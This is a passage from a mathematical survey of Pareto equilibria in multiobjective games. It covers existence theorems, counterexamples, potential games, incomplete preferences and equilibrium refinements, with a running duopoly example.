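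Players who do not know the rules can learn them before choosing weights, because neither the rewards nor the movement between states depends on the weights. Lin and colleagues prove that a single period of exploration is enough to compute approximate weak Pareto equilibria for every choice of weights made later. The exploration needed grows with the number of combinations of actions, which can be exponential in the number of players. The guarantee also assumes that an exact equilibrium of each weighted game can be computed, which is hard in general when the game is not zero-sum.

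## When Pareto equilibria exist in games with continuous strategies

Weighting each player's objectives turns a vector game into a scalar game, so the existence theorems for scalar games apply. Most existence results for Pareto equilibria use this step and differ mainly in what they assume about the weighted sum. Continuous objectives are enough for an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but existence in pure strategies also depends on the shape of the objectives. A game can lack a pure-strategy Pareto equilibrium even when every objective is quasi-concave.

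### Mixed strategies

*Theorem.* Every continuous vector game has a proper Pareto equilibrium in mixed strategies.

To prove this, we give each player i any positive weights λᵢ. The weighted payoff λᵢ · vᵢ is continuous, so by Glicksberg's theorem the weighted game has a mixed equilibrium μ. Expectation is linear, so no player i can raise the weighted sum of their expected payoffs by switching from μᵢ to another mixed strategy.

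We still need the bound L that proper efficiency requires. Suppose a deviation raises objective k by g. Since the weighted sum does not rise, the weighted losses in the other objectives add up to at least λₖg. These losses are spread over at most d − 1 objectives, so some objective l falls by an amount h with λₗh ≥ λₖg/(d − 1). Hence g ≤ (d − 1)(λₗ/λₖ)h, and we can take L to be d − 1 times the largest ratio between two of the player's weights. This is the easier direction of Geoffrion's theorem, and it does not require concavity.

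The strategy sets need not be convex either, so the theorem also covers finite games. It extends to players who compare payoff vectors with a closed convex cone C, provided that C is pointed. Some weights λ then satisfy λ · y > 0 for every nonzero y in C, and an equilibrium of the game with these weights is efficient for that cone. Nishizaki, in *Nondominated equilibrium solutions of multiobjective two-person nonzero-sum games*, states existence in finite two-player games for any polyhedral cone with an interior. This is too broad, because such a cone need not be pointed. For example, a player who trades two objectives one for one and can get (2, 0) or (1, 1) has no efficient strategy, pure or mixed.

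Like Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, objects to the usual definition of a mixed Pareto equilibrium because it can exclude pure equilibria. Ismaili's alternative requires only that every action a player uses with positive probability be efficient among the pure actions. In a finite game, every equilibrium in the usual sense meets this requirement, because a player who used a dominated action could do better by moving its probability to the action that dominates it. The alternative therefore still guarantees that an equilibrium exists in these games, and it also includes every pure equilibrium.

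The equilibrium in the theorem above meets a similar test when strategies are continuous. With probability 1, each player draws a strategy that maximises the weighted payoff and is therefore efficient.

### Pure strategies with concave objectives

*Theorem.* A continuous vector game has a proper Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies if every strategy set is convex and each player's objectives are all concave in that player's own strategy.

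A positively weighted sum of concave functions is concave, and therefore quasi-concave, so the weighted game has a pure equilibrium by the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem. The bound L is the same as before.

The proof works for every choice of positive weights, but existence requires only one, so it is enough that each player has some positive weights for which the weighted sum of payoffs is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. These weights can vary with the other players' strategies, as long as they stay positive and change continuously, because the weighted payoff is then still continuous and players who deviate alone do not change their own weights.

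### One quasi-concave objective per player

A weak Pareto equilibrium needs much less.

*Theorem.* If each strategy set is compact and convex, and each player has at least one continuous objective that is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, the game has a weak Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies.

Suppose the scalar game in which each player cares about only one chosen objective has a pure equilibrium. At that equilibrium, no player can raise their chosen objective by changing only their own strategy, so no player can raise all of their objectives at once. The other objectives can have any shape and need not be continuous.

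As with zero weights in general, the equilibrium is also a Pareto equilibrium if the chosen objective always has a single best reply, though not necessarily a proper one. The duopoly's profit equilibrium, (3, 3), is an example.

### Why quasi-concavity can fail to give a Pareto equilibrium

On [0, 1], both x² and −x are quasi-concave because each is monotonic. Their sum x² − x equals 0 at both endpoints and −¼ at x = ½, so it is not quasi-concave. We therefore cannot simply add up quasi-concave objectives and apply the scalar theorem.

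Other weights solve the problem in this case. If x² has weight w and −x has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum falls throughout the interval whenever w is at most ⅓, so it is quasi-concave. Rescaling the objectives also works, because a strictly increasing transformation of an objective never changes which pure deviations dominate. Replacing x² with its square root x makes both objectives linear. More generally, a pure Pareto equilibrium exists if every objective is a strictly increasing transformation of a continuous function that is concave in the player's own strategy. The transformation may change the bound L, so the equilibrium may not be proper in the original units.

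Neither remedy works for all quasi-concave objectives. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0, 1], and their payoffs are

v₁ = ( (½ − y)x, max{0, x − y} ), v₂ = −(x − y)².

Every objective is continuous and quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. Player 2's only best reply is y = x, so a Pareto equilibrium would need an x that is an efficient reply to itself. Player 1's efficient replies are as follows:

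- If y is below ½, the first objective rises with x and the second never falls, so only x = 1 is efficient.
- If y = ½, the first objective is always 0 and the second is highest at x = 1, so again only x = 1 is efficient.
- If y is above ½, the first objective falls as x rises, while the second is 0 up to x = y and rises after that. The efficient replies are 0 and every x greater than y.

No x is an efficient reply to itself, so the game has no Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies.

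Kakutani's theorem does not apply because the set of efficient replies can fail to be convex or closed. The efficient replies to y = ¾, for example, are 0 and every number above ¾ up to and including 1, a set with neither property. Ranking replies by the first objective and using the second only to break ties does not help. Player 1 then replies with 1 when y is at most ½ and with 0 when y is above ½, so the reply jumps across the diagonal and never equals y.

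Weighting the payoffs fails at the same point. For y above ½, a weighted sum with weights λ₁ and λ₂ falls as x increases to y. It is therefore quasi-concave only if it does not rise afterwards, which requires λ₂ ≤ λ₁(y − ½). As y approaches ½ from above, λ₂ must approach zero, so no positive weights satisfy the condition for every y, even if they vary continuously with y.

The game still has weaker kinds of equilibrium. Every profile with x = y ≥ ½ is a weak Pareto equilibrium, because player 1 can raise the first objective only by choosing a lower number and the second only by choosing a higher one. When y = ½, player 1 cannot raise the first objective at all. The game also has mixed Pareto equilibria. In one of them, with equal weights, player 1 chooses 1 with probability ¾ and 0 with probability ¼, and player 2 chooses ¾.

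### Players divided into coalitions

Zhao proves that solutions exist for games in which the players form fixed coalitions. The members of each coalition choose their strategies together and take the other coalitions' strategies as given. There are two kinds of solution, which differ in how a coalition chooses its strategies.

In a *hybrid solution*, each coalition's choice is in its core, meaning that no group of its members could guarantee every member of the group more in every objective, whatever the rest of the coalition did. In a *quasi-hybrid solution*, each coalition combines all its members' objectives into one vector and chooses a properly efficient joint strategy. If every coalition has one member, a hybrid solution is a weak Pareto equilibrium and a quasi-hybrid solution is a proper Pareto equilibrium.

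Suppose that the two firms in the duopoly form one coalition, and that neither can produce more than 4.5. If each produces 2.25, their total profit reaches its maximum of 20.25, so they cannot both earn more profit. Each firm then earns 10.125, but a firm acting alone can guarantee itself only about 5.06, because the other might produce 4.5. The outputs are therefore in the core. They are not a weak Pareto equilibrium when the firms act separately, because either firm would increase both its profit and its revenue by producing more.

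For both existence theorems, Zhao assumes that strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex, and that all the objectives of a coalition's members are continuous and quasi-concave in the coalition's joint strategy.

The proof for hybrid solutions splits each player into several image players, one for each objective, divides the player's choice variables among them, and then applies a theorem for scalar payoffs. This division requires that the player can choose each variable independently of the others, which is not the case when the strategy set is a disc, for example. We can repair the proof by giving all of the player's variables to one image player and letting the others choose numbers that affect nobody's payoff. Each group of original players then controls the same choices as the corresponding group of image players, so the theorem on hybrid solutions holds as stated.

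The theorem for quasi-hybrid solutions is false as stated. Its proof wrongly assumes that the sum of a coalition's objectives is quasi-concave whenever each objective is. If each player is a separate coalition, the two-player game above satisfies all the theorem's assumptions but has no Pareto equilibrium, and therefore no quasi-hybrid solution. The theorem holds if each coalition's objectives are concave in its joint strategy.

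It is also enough for some positively weighted sum of the coalition's objectives to be quasi-concave. When the two firms act together, none of their four objectives is concave in both outputs at once, but their sum is T(21 − 2T), where T is total output. This sum is concave and reaches its maximum at T = 5.25, so every division of that output between the firms is properly efficient for the coalition.

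### Ky Fan's inequality

Several authors prove existence without working directly with best replies. Wang (1991), in *An existence theorem for a Pareto equilibrium*, used a fixed-point theorem under convexity and compactness assumptions. Yu and Yuan (1998) also used an inequality due to Ky Fan. For the present purpose, we can state it as follows. Let S be a nonempty compact convex set, and let φ(s, t) be a function of two points of S such that

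- φ(s, s) = 0 for every s;
- φ is lower semicontinuous in s for each fixed t;
- φ is quasi-concave in t for each fixed s.

Then some point ŝ satisfies φ(ŝ, t) ≤ 0 for every t.

The proof uses a lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz. Suppose each point t has a closed set F(t), and every weighted average of finitely many points t₁, …, tₘ lies in at least one of F(t₁), …, F(tₘ). Then any finitely many of the sets F(t) have a point in common. For Fan's inequality, let F(t) be the set of points s with φ(s, t) ≤ 0, which is closed because φ is lower semicontinuous in s. If an average s of t₁, …, tₘ lay in none of their sets, φ(s, tⱼ) would be positive for every j. Quasi-concavity in t would then make φ(s, s) positive, but it is zero. So the lemma applies, and by compactness all the sets F(t) share a point, which is ŝ.

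To find an equilibrium, Patriche (2013), in *Existence of equilibrium for multiobjective games in abstract convex spaces*, fixes weights λᵢ and, in terms of payoffs to maximise, applies an inequality of this kind to

φ(s, t) = Σᵢ λᵢ · ( vᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(s) ).

This adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from sᵢ to tᵢ. At ŝ, the sum is not positive for any t. If t differs from ŝ only in player i's strategy, the other terms are zero and the sum is player i's gain, so player i cannot gain by switching. Therefore ŝ is an equilibrium of the weighted game.

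Patriche's setting requires only a rule that assigns a "hull" to each finite set of strategies and satisfies the same intersection lemma for closed sets, so strategies need not be ones that can be added or averaged in the usual way. However, φ must be quasi-concave in all the players' strategies together, which can fail even in a trivial game. If player 1 receives x² and player 2 receives −y, with x and y in [0, 1], the equilibrium is (1, 0). But x² − y is not quasi-concave, so this form of the argument cannot be used to prove that the equilibrium exists.

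Yu and Yuan's theorem avoids the problem by treating each player's strategy separately. As Shiraishi and Kuroiwa (2013) restate it in *Existence of Pareto Equilibria for Multiobjective Games Without Compactness*, each strategy set is a nonempty compact convex subset of a Hausdorff topological vector space, a class that includes Euclidean space and many infinite-dimensional spaces. Each player has fixed nonnegative weights, not all zero. For payoffs to maximise, the player's weighted sum must be

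- upper semicontinuous in all the strategies together;
- lower semicontinuous in the other players' strategies when the player's own strategy is fixed;
- quasi-concave in the player's own strategy.

The game then has a weak Pareto equilibrium, and a Pareto equilibrium if all the weights are positive.

The theorem still requires suitable weights. In Euclidean space, it also follows from applying Dasgupta and Maskin's pure-strategy theorem to the weighted game. It allows individual objectives to jump if the jumps cancel in the weighted sum, and it covers more general strategy spaces. For a continuous vector game, its conditions reduce to the earlier ones of convex strategy sets and a quasi-concave weighted sum.

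### Strategy sets without an upper limit

Shiraishi and Kuroiwa extend the result to closed convex strategy sets in Euclidean space that may be unbounded. They assume a slightly stronger form of quasi-concavity. If two strategies give different weighted payoffs, every strategy strictly between them must give a higher weighted payoff than the worse of the two.

They also need a condition that stops equilibria from escaping to infinity. Suppose a sequence of profiles grows without bound and, for each alternative profile, no player would gain in every objective by switching to their part of the alternative from some point in the sequence onwards. Then, for some profile in the sequence, there must be a smaller profile u such that no player loses in any objective by switching alone to their part of u.

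The proof restricts the game to strategies of size at most m and finds a weighted equilibrium for each m. If one of these equilibria lies strictly within its bound, it is also an equilibrium of the full game, because if a player could gain by switching to a strategy outside the bound, a small enough step towards that strategy would also be profitable and would stay within the bound. If all the equilibria lie on their bounds, the condition gives a smaller profile that is just as good for every player, and the same argument applies to that profile.

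The duopoly meets this condition without the cap of 6 on each firm's output, if we measure the size of a profile by the larger output and keep the same formulas for profit and revenue. A firm that produces more than 6 raises both its profit and its revenue by cutting output to 6, whatever its rival produces. The condition fails if a player wants to name as large a number as possible.

### Potential games

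Some games have pure Pareto equilibria even without concavity or convexity. A vector game has an *exact potential* if there is a single vector-valued function Φ of all players' strategies such that, whenever one player changes strategy, each component of that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the corresponding component of Φ.

*Theorem.* A continuous vector game with an exact potential has a proper Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies.

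The proof uses a profile that maximises a positively weighted sum λ · Φ. At this profile, no player can raise λ · vᵢ by changing only their own strategy, because doing so would also raise λ · Φ. Such a profile exists because the strategy sets are compact and Φ is continuous. Φ is continuous because the payoffs are continuous and changing one player's strategy at a time can turn any profile into any other.

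Suppose two players choose x and y from [0, 1]. Both receive (x − y)² as their first payoff, and their second payoffs are −x for player 1 and −y for player 2. The first payoff is not quasi-concave, but the game has a potential, Φ = ((x − y)², −x − y). With weights 1 and ½, the weighted sum of Φ's components is highest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both profiles are proper Pareto equilibria.

Ismaili shows that the Pareto equilibria of a potential game are exactly its *locally efficient* profiles, at which no single player can move the potential Φ to a vector that dominates its current value. Ismaili also says that existence extends from finite to compact action sets, but this needs continuity. For example, suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives x when x is below 1 and 0 when x = 1. The payoff is its own potential, and there is no best choice.

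For finite games without a potential, Ismaili shows that the expected number of pure Pareto equilibria is βⁿ if each of n players has exactly β efficient replies, chosen at random, to every combination of the others' actions. With five players and two efficient replies each, the actual number is between 16 and 48 with probability at least ⅞. With a single objective and no ties, β is 1, so the expected number is 1 for any number of players.

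Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso, in *Cooperative vs Noncooperative Scenarios in Multi-Objective Potential games*, allow the change in a payoff to be a positive multiple of the change in the potential, and the multiple can differ across players and objectives. In their games, each objective combines a term that all players share with a term that depends only on the player's own strategy. If a profile minimizes the sum of the potentials weighted by πⱼ, it is an equilibrium in which player i weights objective j by πⱼ divided by that player's multiple for the objective. They assume convex costs, but the proof of this result does not use convexity.

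The duopoly is a potential game. Its potentials for profit and revenue are

P₁ = 9(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂ and P₂ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂.

Maximising wP₁ + (1 − w)P₂ gives q₁ = q₂ = 4 − w. The Pareto optima of the two potentials therefore form only the line segment from (3, 3) to (4, 4), although the Pareto equilibria fill a parallelogram. The method applies the same w to both firms, so it misses equilibria in which the firms weight profit and revenue differently.

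In an example from Lampariello and colleagues, the Pareto optima of the potentials are only a small part of the set of Pareto equilibria. Two players choose x₁ and x₂ from [0, 1] and share a cost term c = ¼(x₂ − x₁ + 1)². Player i minimizes two costs, c + xᵢ and c − xᵢ. When player i changes xᵢ, c changes by less than xᵢ does, so one of the player's costs falls and the other rises. Every profile is therefore a Pareto equilibrium, as Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso note in a companion paper, *Multi-Objective Potential Games via Hypervolume Maximization*. The Pareto optima of the potentials lie only on two edges of the square, where x₂ = 0 or x₁ = 1.

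When players minimise costs, the potentials can recover every equilibrium that positive weights select if only one objective per player depends on the other players' strategies and the shared term in that objective is jointly convex in all the strategies. An objective that depends only on the player's own strategy has many potentials, because any positively weighted sum of the players' separate terms is a potential. We can choose these weights to account for differences in how the players value their objectives.

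### Discontinuous objectives

The existence theorems for discontinuous scalar games also apply once each player's payoffs are combined into a weighted sum. Suppose the two firms set prices instead of outputs, and each puts weight w on profit and 1 − w on revenue, where 0 < w < 1. As before, each firm then acts as if each unit cost 3w to produce. The weighted game is better-reply secure for the same reasons as the game with profit alone, so it has a pure equilibrium by Reny's 1999 theorem. In this equilibrium, both firms charge 3w.

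With w = ⅔, the price is 2 and each firm sells 5 units, for a revenue of 10 and a loss of 5. A firm that raised its price would avoid the loss but give up all its revenue, while a slight price cut would roughly double both its revenue and its loss. Either change improves one payoff only by worsening the other, so the outcome is a Pareto equilibrium even though both firms sell below cost.

We have to check the conditions for the weighted sum, not for each objective separately. A firm might have one strategy that protects its profit against small changes by its rivals and another that protects its revenue, but none that protects both.

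### Preferences without a complete ranking

Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem of 1975 needs no weights and no payoff functions. For each profile s, let Pᵢ(s) be the set of strategies that player i strictly prefers to sᵢ when the others play s₋ᵢ. The preferences need not be complete or transitive. If the strategy sets are nonempty, compact and convex subsets of Euclidean space, an equilibrium exists under two conditions:

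- Pᵢ has an *open graph*, which means that a deviation the player strictly prefers remains strictly preferred after small enough changes in the deviation and in the original profile;
- sᵢ is never a weighted average of strategies in Pᵢ(s).

To apply this to weak Pareto equilibria, let Pᵢ(s) contain the strategies that raise all of player i's objectives. If the objectives are continuous, Pᵢ has an open graph. The averaging condition holds if at least one objective is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. If sᵢ were an average of strategies that all raised this objective, quasi-concavity would require the objective at sᵢ to exceed its own value, which is impossible.

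This result is stronger than the earlier one for weak Pareto equilibria, because the quasi-concave objective can change with the others' strategies. Suppose player 1 receives

( (y − ½)(x − ½)², (½ − y)(x − ¼)² ).

The first objective is concave in x when y is at most ½, and the second is concave in x when y is at least ½. Neither is quasi-concave in x for every y, so we could not choose one objective in advance. But the theorem still gives a weak Pareto equilibrium if player 2 also meets the theorem's conditions.

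For ordinary Pareto equilibria, Pᵢ(s) must also contain deviations that raise one objective and leave another unchanged. After a tiny change in the profile, the same deviation can slightly lower the objective it had left unchanged, so the graph of Pᵢ may not be open. This happens in the two-player game above that has no pure Pareto equilibrium. At x = y = ½, switching to 1 raises player 1's second objective and leaves the first unchanged. If x and y are both slightly above ½, the same switch lowers the first objective.

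Bich and Laraki (2015), in *Abstract Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules*, find a similar problem when a player is unsure of the payoff at a point where it jumps. In their example, player 1 chooses x₁ and player 2 chooses x₂, both from [0, 1]. Player 1 receives 1 − x₁(1 − x₂), except at (0, 1), where the payoff may be either −1 or 1. Player 2 receives 1 − (1 − x₁ − x₂)². Player 2's best reply is always 1 − x₁, and player 1's is 0 whenever x₂ is below 1, so only (0, 1) could be an equilibrium.

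Any positive x₁ gives player 1 a payoff of 1 for sure, but the payoff at (0, 1) might already be 1. So (0, 1) is an equilibrium if player 1 switches only when the payoff is certain to rise, but not if player 1 also switches when the payoff might rise and cannot fall. If we treat the two possible payoffs as two objectives, the first rule corresponds to weak Pareto equilibrium and the second to Pareto equilibrium. Under their assumptions, Bich and Laraki derive the existence of a weak Pareto equilibrium from Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem. They also prove that some choice of the uncertain payoffs produces a game with an equilibrium, which in this example is a payoff of 1 at (0, 1).

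In 2016, Reny extended the results on discontinuous games to preferences that rank all outcomes but need not come from a payoff function. With compact convex strategy sets and convex preferences, an equilibrium exists if the preferences satisfy *point security*. This means that, for each profile that is not an equilibrium, every player has a fixed deviation such that, at any nearby profile, some player strictly prefers the outcome of their deviation to that profile against every nearby choice by the others.

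Dominance leaves some payoff vectors unranked, so we have to complete the players' preferences before using this theorem. One way is to rank outcomes by the first objective and break ties with the second. Every equilibrium under this ranking is a Pareto equilibrium, but point security may fail. It must fail in the game with no pure Pareto equilibrium, because that game meets the theorem's other conditions.

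Complementarity can replace convexity in some games. Strategies are complements when a player has more reason to choose a higher strategy if the others do. *Complementarity with incomplete preferences* (2010) shows that the standard complementarity conditions do not guarantee a pure equilibrium when preferences are incomplete, and adds a condition, monotone closure, that guarantees one.

### Strategy sets that depend on the other players

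If each player's available strategies depend on what the others choose, a *generalised Pareto equilibrium* is a profile in which every player's strategy is available to them and no player has an available deviation that dominates it. Suppose each player's set of available strategies is always nonempty and convex, and the correspondence from the others' strategies to this set has a closed graph and is lower hemicontinuous. Then, by Debreu's theorem, a generalised Pareto equilibrium exists if each player also has a continuous, positively weighted sum of payoffs that is quasi-concave in their own strategy. If the weights are only nonnegative, the theorem gives a weak generalised Pareto equilibrium. The earlier result for a shared constraint also carries over if each player's weighted sum is concave in their own strategy.

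*Equilibrium existence results for a class of discontinuous games* (Patriche, 2013) weakens the lower hemicontinuity condition. The method slightly enlarges each set of available strategies, keeps the part inside a fixed compact set, and imposes the continuity condition on the result. This removes some isolated jumps. In one example, the available strategies are [2 − x, 2] when x is below 1, {4} when x is 1, and [1, 2] when x is above 1. Enlarging the sets and taking limits fills in the interval [1, 2] at x = 1.

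The conclusion is weaker too, because a player's equilibrium strategy need only be a limit of strategies available at nearby profiles. In the example, the player's strategy could be 1.5 at an equilibrium with x = 1, although only 4 is available there, which cannot happen if the graph is closed.

### Hypotheses and conclusions

Unless a row says otherwise, strategy sets are nonempty compact metric spaces, payoffs are continuous and equilibria are in pure strategies.

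| Assumptions | What exists |
|---|---|
| None beyond those above | Proper Pareto equilibrium in mixed strategies |
| Convex strategy sets; every objective concave in the player's own strategy | Proper Pareto equilibrium |
| Convex strategy sets; for each player, some positively weighted sum quasi-concave in own strategy | Proper Pareto equilibrium |
| Convex strategy sets; one objective per player always has a single best reply | Pareto equilibrium |
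| Convex strategy sets; every objective a strictly increasing transformation of a continuous function concave in own strategy | Pareto equilibrium |
| Convex strategy sets; one objective per player quasi-concave in own strategy | Weak Pareto equilibrium |
| Convex strategy sets in Euclidean space; against any strategies of the others, at least one objective quasi-concave in own strategy | Weak Pareto equilibrium |
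| Convex strategy sets; every objective quasi-concave in own strategy | Weak Pareto equilibrium, but possibly no Pareto equilibrium |
| A potential for every objective | Proper Pareto equilibrium |
| Coalitions; convex strategy sets in Euclidean space; members' objectives quasi-concave in the joint strategy | Hybrid solution |
| Coalitions; convex strategy sets in Euclidean space; members' objectives concave in the joint strategy | Quasi-hybrid solution |
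| Discontinuous payoffs; convex strategy sets; a positively weighted game that is quasi-concave and better-reply secure | Proper Pareto equilibrium |
| Available strategies depend on the others, under Debreu's conditions; some positively weighted sum quasi-concave in own strategy | Generalised Pareto equilibrium |

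## Narrowing down many equilibria

In the duopoly, the Pareto equilibria fill a parallelogram, and a firm's equilibrium output can be anything from 2 to 5 units. Such a wide range is of limited use as a prediction. In *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade observed that such games tend to have many equilibria, because players who cannot rank every pair of outcomes have fewer deviations they prefer.

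Finite games with a single payoff per player rarely have this problem. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that almost every such game has a finite, odd number of mixed equilibria. Some have a continuum, but a small change in the payoffs usually removes it. De Marco and Morgan (2009), in *On Multicriteria Games with Uncountable Sets of Equilibria*, showed that vector games are different. In one of their examples, player 1 has two objectives and player 2 has one:

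| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | (1, 0); 1 | (1, 0); 0 |
| **Bottom** | (0, 1); 0 | (0, 1); 1 |

If player 1 chooses Top with probability p, player 1's expected payoff is (p, 1 − p). None of these vectors dominates another, so every p is an efficient reply. Player 2 chooses Left when p is above ½ and Right when p is below ½, and is indifferent at ½. The equilibria therefore form an unbroken path from (Bottom, Right) to (Top, Left). Changing all the payoffs slightly moves the point at which player 2 switches, but neither row comes to dominate the other, so every game close to this one also has a continuum of equilibria. De Marco and Morgan's second example has the same property, although player 1's efficient replies there depend on what player 2 does.

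### Equilibria that hold under all weights

A Pareto equilibrium may depend on weights that an analyst does not know. Voorneveld, Grahn and Dufwenberg (2000), in *Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games*, therefore proposed keeping only the ideal equilibria, which are the profiles that remain equilibria whatever importance the players attach to their objectives. Deepan and colleagues prove this connection with weights for players who use cones to rank payoff vectors.

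*Theorem.* Suppose each player i has a closed convex cone Cᵢ and a set Gᵢ of weight vectors such that a vector y lies in Cᵢ exactly when λ · y ≥ 0 for every λ in Gᵢ. Then a profile is an ideal equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium of the weighted game for every choice of one weight vector from each Gᵢ.

The proof compares a profile s with a deviation c by player i. The strategy sᵢ is ideal if vᵢ(s) − vᵢ(c, s₋ᵢ) lies in Cᵢ for every c. By the choice of Gᵢ, this means λ · vᵢ(s) ≥ λ · vᵢ(c, s₋ᵢ) for every c and every λ in Gᵢ. So sᵢ is ideal exactly when it is a best reply under every weight in Gᵢ.

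The dual cone of Cᵢ always works as Gᵢ, but a much smaller set is often enough. With componentwise comparison, Gᵢ needs only d members, each putting all the weight on one objective. We also do not have to try every combination of the players' weights, because a player's best replies do not depend on how the others weight their objectives. Each of a player's weightings only has to appear in at least one of the scalar games. Voorneveld and colleagues show that the number of scalar games needed is at most the largest number of objectives any player has.

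In the duopoly, checking two games is enough to show that no ideal equilibrium exists, because the profit game's only equilibrium is (3, 3) and the revenue game's is (4, 4).

Ideal equilibria seldom exist because each player needs a single strategy that is best in every objective. A player who chooses t from [0, 1] and receives (t, 1 − t) has no such strategy. In other cases, one may exist only by coincidence. If the objectives are −(x − a)² and −(x − b)², the player has such a strategy only when a = b.

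A continuous vector game has an ideal equilibrium in pure strategies if each player has an ideal reply to every combination of the others' strategies, strategy sets are convex, and each player's objectives are quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. When an ideal reply exists, any strategy that maximises the sum of a player's objectives also maximises each one separately. The strategies that maximise one objective form a convex set, so those that maximise all of them do too, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

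Voorneveld and colleagues found a class of games with ideal equilibria through a link to potential games. The prisoner's dilemma with a sentence and a fine shows how such a link can work. A suspect who switches from cooperating to defecting raises both the number of defectors and each of their own payoffs. Mutual defection has the most defectors, so neither suspect can improve either payoff by switching alone. More generally, if some function P of all the strategies rises whenever a player's deviation raises any of that player's objectives, then every profile that maximises P is an ideal equilibrium.

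This condition is very restrictive, because a function P can satisfy it only if a player's objectives never conflict. If a deviation raised one objective and lowered another, P would have to rise both when the player deviated and when the player switched back, which is impossible. *A note on ideal Nash equilibrium in multicriteria games* (2008) proves existence differently, by combining a theorem on maximal elements with the characterisation by Voorneveld and colleagues.

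### Equilibria that survive small changes in the game

Another way to narrow down the equilibria is to discard those that a tiny change in the payoffs would destroy, since analysts rarely know payoffs exactly. Two games are close if their payoffs differ only slightly at every strategy profile, and E(G) is the set of equilibria of the game G.

- E is *upper semicontinuous* at G if, for every open set that contains E(G), all the equilibria of every game close enough to G also lie in that set. A small change in the game then creates no equilibrium far from the old ones.
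- An equilibrium of G is *essential* if, for any tolerance, every game close enough to G has an equilibrium within that tolerance of it. Wu and Jiang introduced this idea in 1962.
- E is *lower semicontinuous* at G if every equilibrium of G is essential, and *continuous* if it is also upper semicontinuous.

Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives zx. When z = 0, every x is an equilibrium. When z is slightly positive, the only equilibrium is x = 1, and when z is slightly negative, it is x = 0. Upper semicontinuity holds at z = 0, but none of the equilibria there is essential.

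Deepan and colleagues use a version of this example to show why the difference matters. A leader first chooses z from [0, 1] and wants z − x to be as low as possible, where x is the other player's choice. Any positive z makes the other player choose 1, which gives the leader z − 1. At z = 0 the other player might choose 0, which would give the leader 0. A leader who expects the worst therefore has no best choice, because there is no smallest positive z.

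Their main theorem concerns ideal equilibria. It assumes that

- strategy sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are continuous;
- each player's set of available strategies is nonempty and compact, and varies continuously with the others' strategies;
- each player ranks payoff vectors with a closed cone.

If a sequence of such games converges to a game G, and a sequence of their ideal equilibria converges to a profile s, then s is an ideal equilibrium of G. The set of ideal equilibria is therefore upper semicontinuous on the class of games that have at least one. Neither the strategy sets nor the cones need to be convex.

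The proof takes a limit, as in step 4 of the proof that pure equilibria exist. Let sᵐ be an ideal equilibrium of the m-th game, and let c be a deviation available to player i at s. Because the available strategies vary continuously, there are deviations cᵐ available at sᵐ that converge to c. For every m, player i's cone contains the payoff vector at sᵐ minus the payoff vector from deviating to cᵐ. The cone is closed, so it also contains the limit of these differences.

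Allowing nonconvex cones extends the theorem to weak Pareto equilibria. Let C contain every vector with at least one nonnegative component. This cone is closed but not convex, since it contains (1, −5) and (−5, 1) but not their average, (−2, −2). A strategy is ideal for C if no alternative is better in every objective. This is the definition of weak efficiency, so the ideal equilibria for C are the weak Pareto equilibria.

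We can describe Pareto equilibria in the same way, using the cone that contains zero and every vector with at least one positive component. However, the theorem does not apply because this cone is not closed: it contains (1/m, −1) for every m but not the limit, (0, −1).

Yang and Yang (2016) had already found this difference in population games, where people in large groups choose from finite lists and payoffs depend on the share of each group that makes each choice. In *Stability of Weakly Pareto-Nash Equilibria and Pareto-Nash Equilibria for Multiobjective Population Games*, they proved that the set of weak Pareto equilibria is upper semicontinuous and gave an example in which the set of Pareto equilibria is not.

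In the example, one group has two strategies. The second strategy always gives one unit more of the first objective and the same amount of the second, so everyone uses it in the only Pareto equilibrium. If the first strategy is changed to give 1/m more of the second objective, neither strategy dominates the other, and every division of the group between them is part of a Pareto equilibrium. This is true however large m is, so an arbitrarily small change creates equilibria far from the original one. All these divisions were already weak Pareto equilibria before the change.

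Upper semicontinuity also implies, by a theorem of Fort, that the equilibrium set is continuous for most games. Yang and Yang apply this theorem to weak Pareto equilibria in population games, and Deepan and colleagues apply it to ideal equilibria. "Most" means a dense set that contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets, and such a set can have probability zero. For ideal equilibria, the result covers only changes after which the game still has an ideal equilibrium. In the example with objectives −(x − a)² and −(x − b)², the ideal choice moves smoothly if a and b move together, but it disappears if only one of them moves.

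For most games, then, every weak Pareto equilibrium is essential, so keeping only the essential ones does not narrow the set. De Marco and Morgan's example is one of these games, because after a small change in the payoffs, the new path of equilibria passes close to every point of the old one.

De Marco and Morgan instead recommend testing equilibria against small changes in the weights. An equilibrium passes if, after any such change, the weighted game still has an equilibrium close to it. Suppose player 1 chooses Top with probability ¼ and player 2 chooses Right. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the weights are equal, and would choose Top for certain if the first objective had slightly more weight, so this equilibrium fails. Only (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) pass.

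This test removes equilibria in which a player randomises only because the weights make two strategies equally good. In the duopoly, firm i's output is 4 − 2wᵢ + wⱼ, which changes only slightly when the weights change slightly, so the test removes no point of the parallelogram.

### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Selten's *perfect equilibria* allow for small mistakes. They are the limits of equilibria in games where players must give every action at least a small probability, as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero. In ordinary games, this requirement often eliminates equilibria that rely on one player being certain that another will avoid some action.

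Borm, van Megen and Tijs extended the idea to vector games in *A perfectness concept for multicriteria games* (1999) and proved that perfect equilibria exist. But these equilibria do not correspond exactly to the perfect equilibria of the weighted games, so we cannot find them simply by choosing weights and applying Selten's test. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade hinted that refinements of this kind are less promising than hoped.

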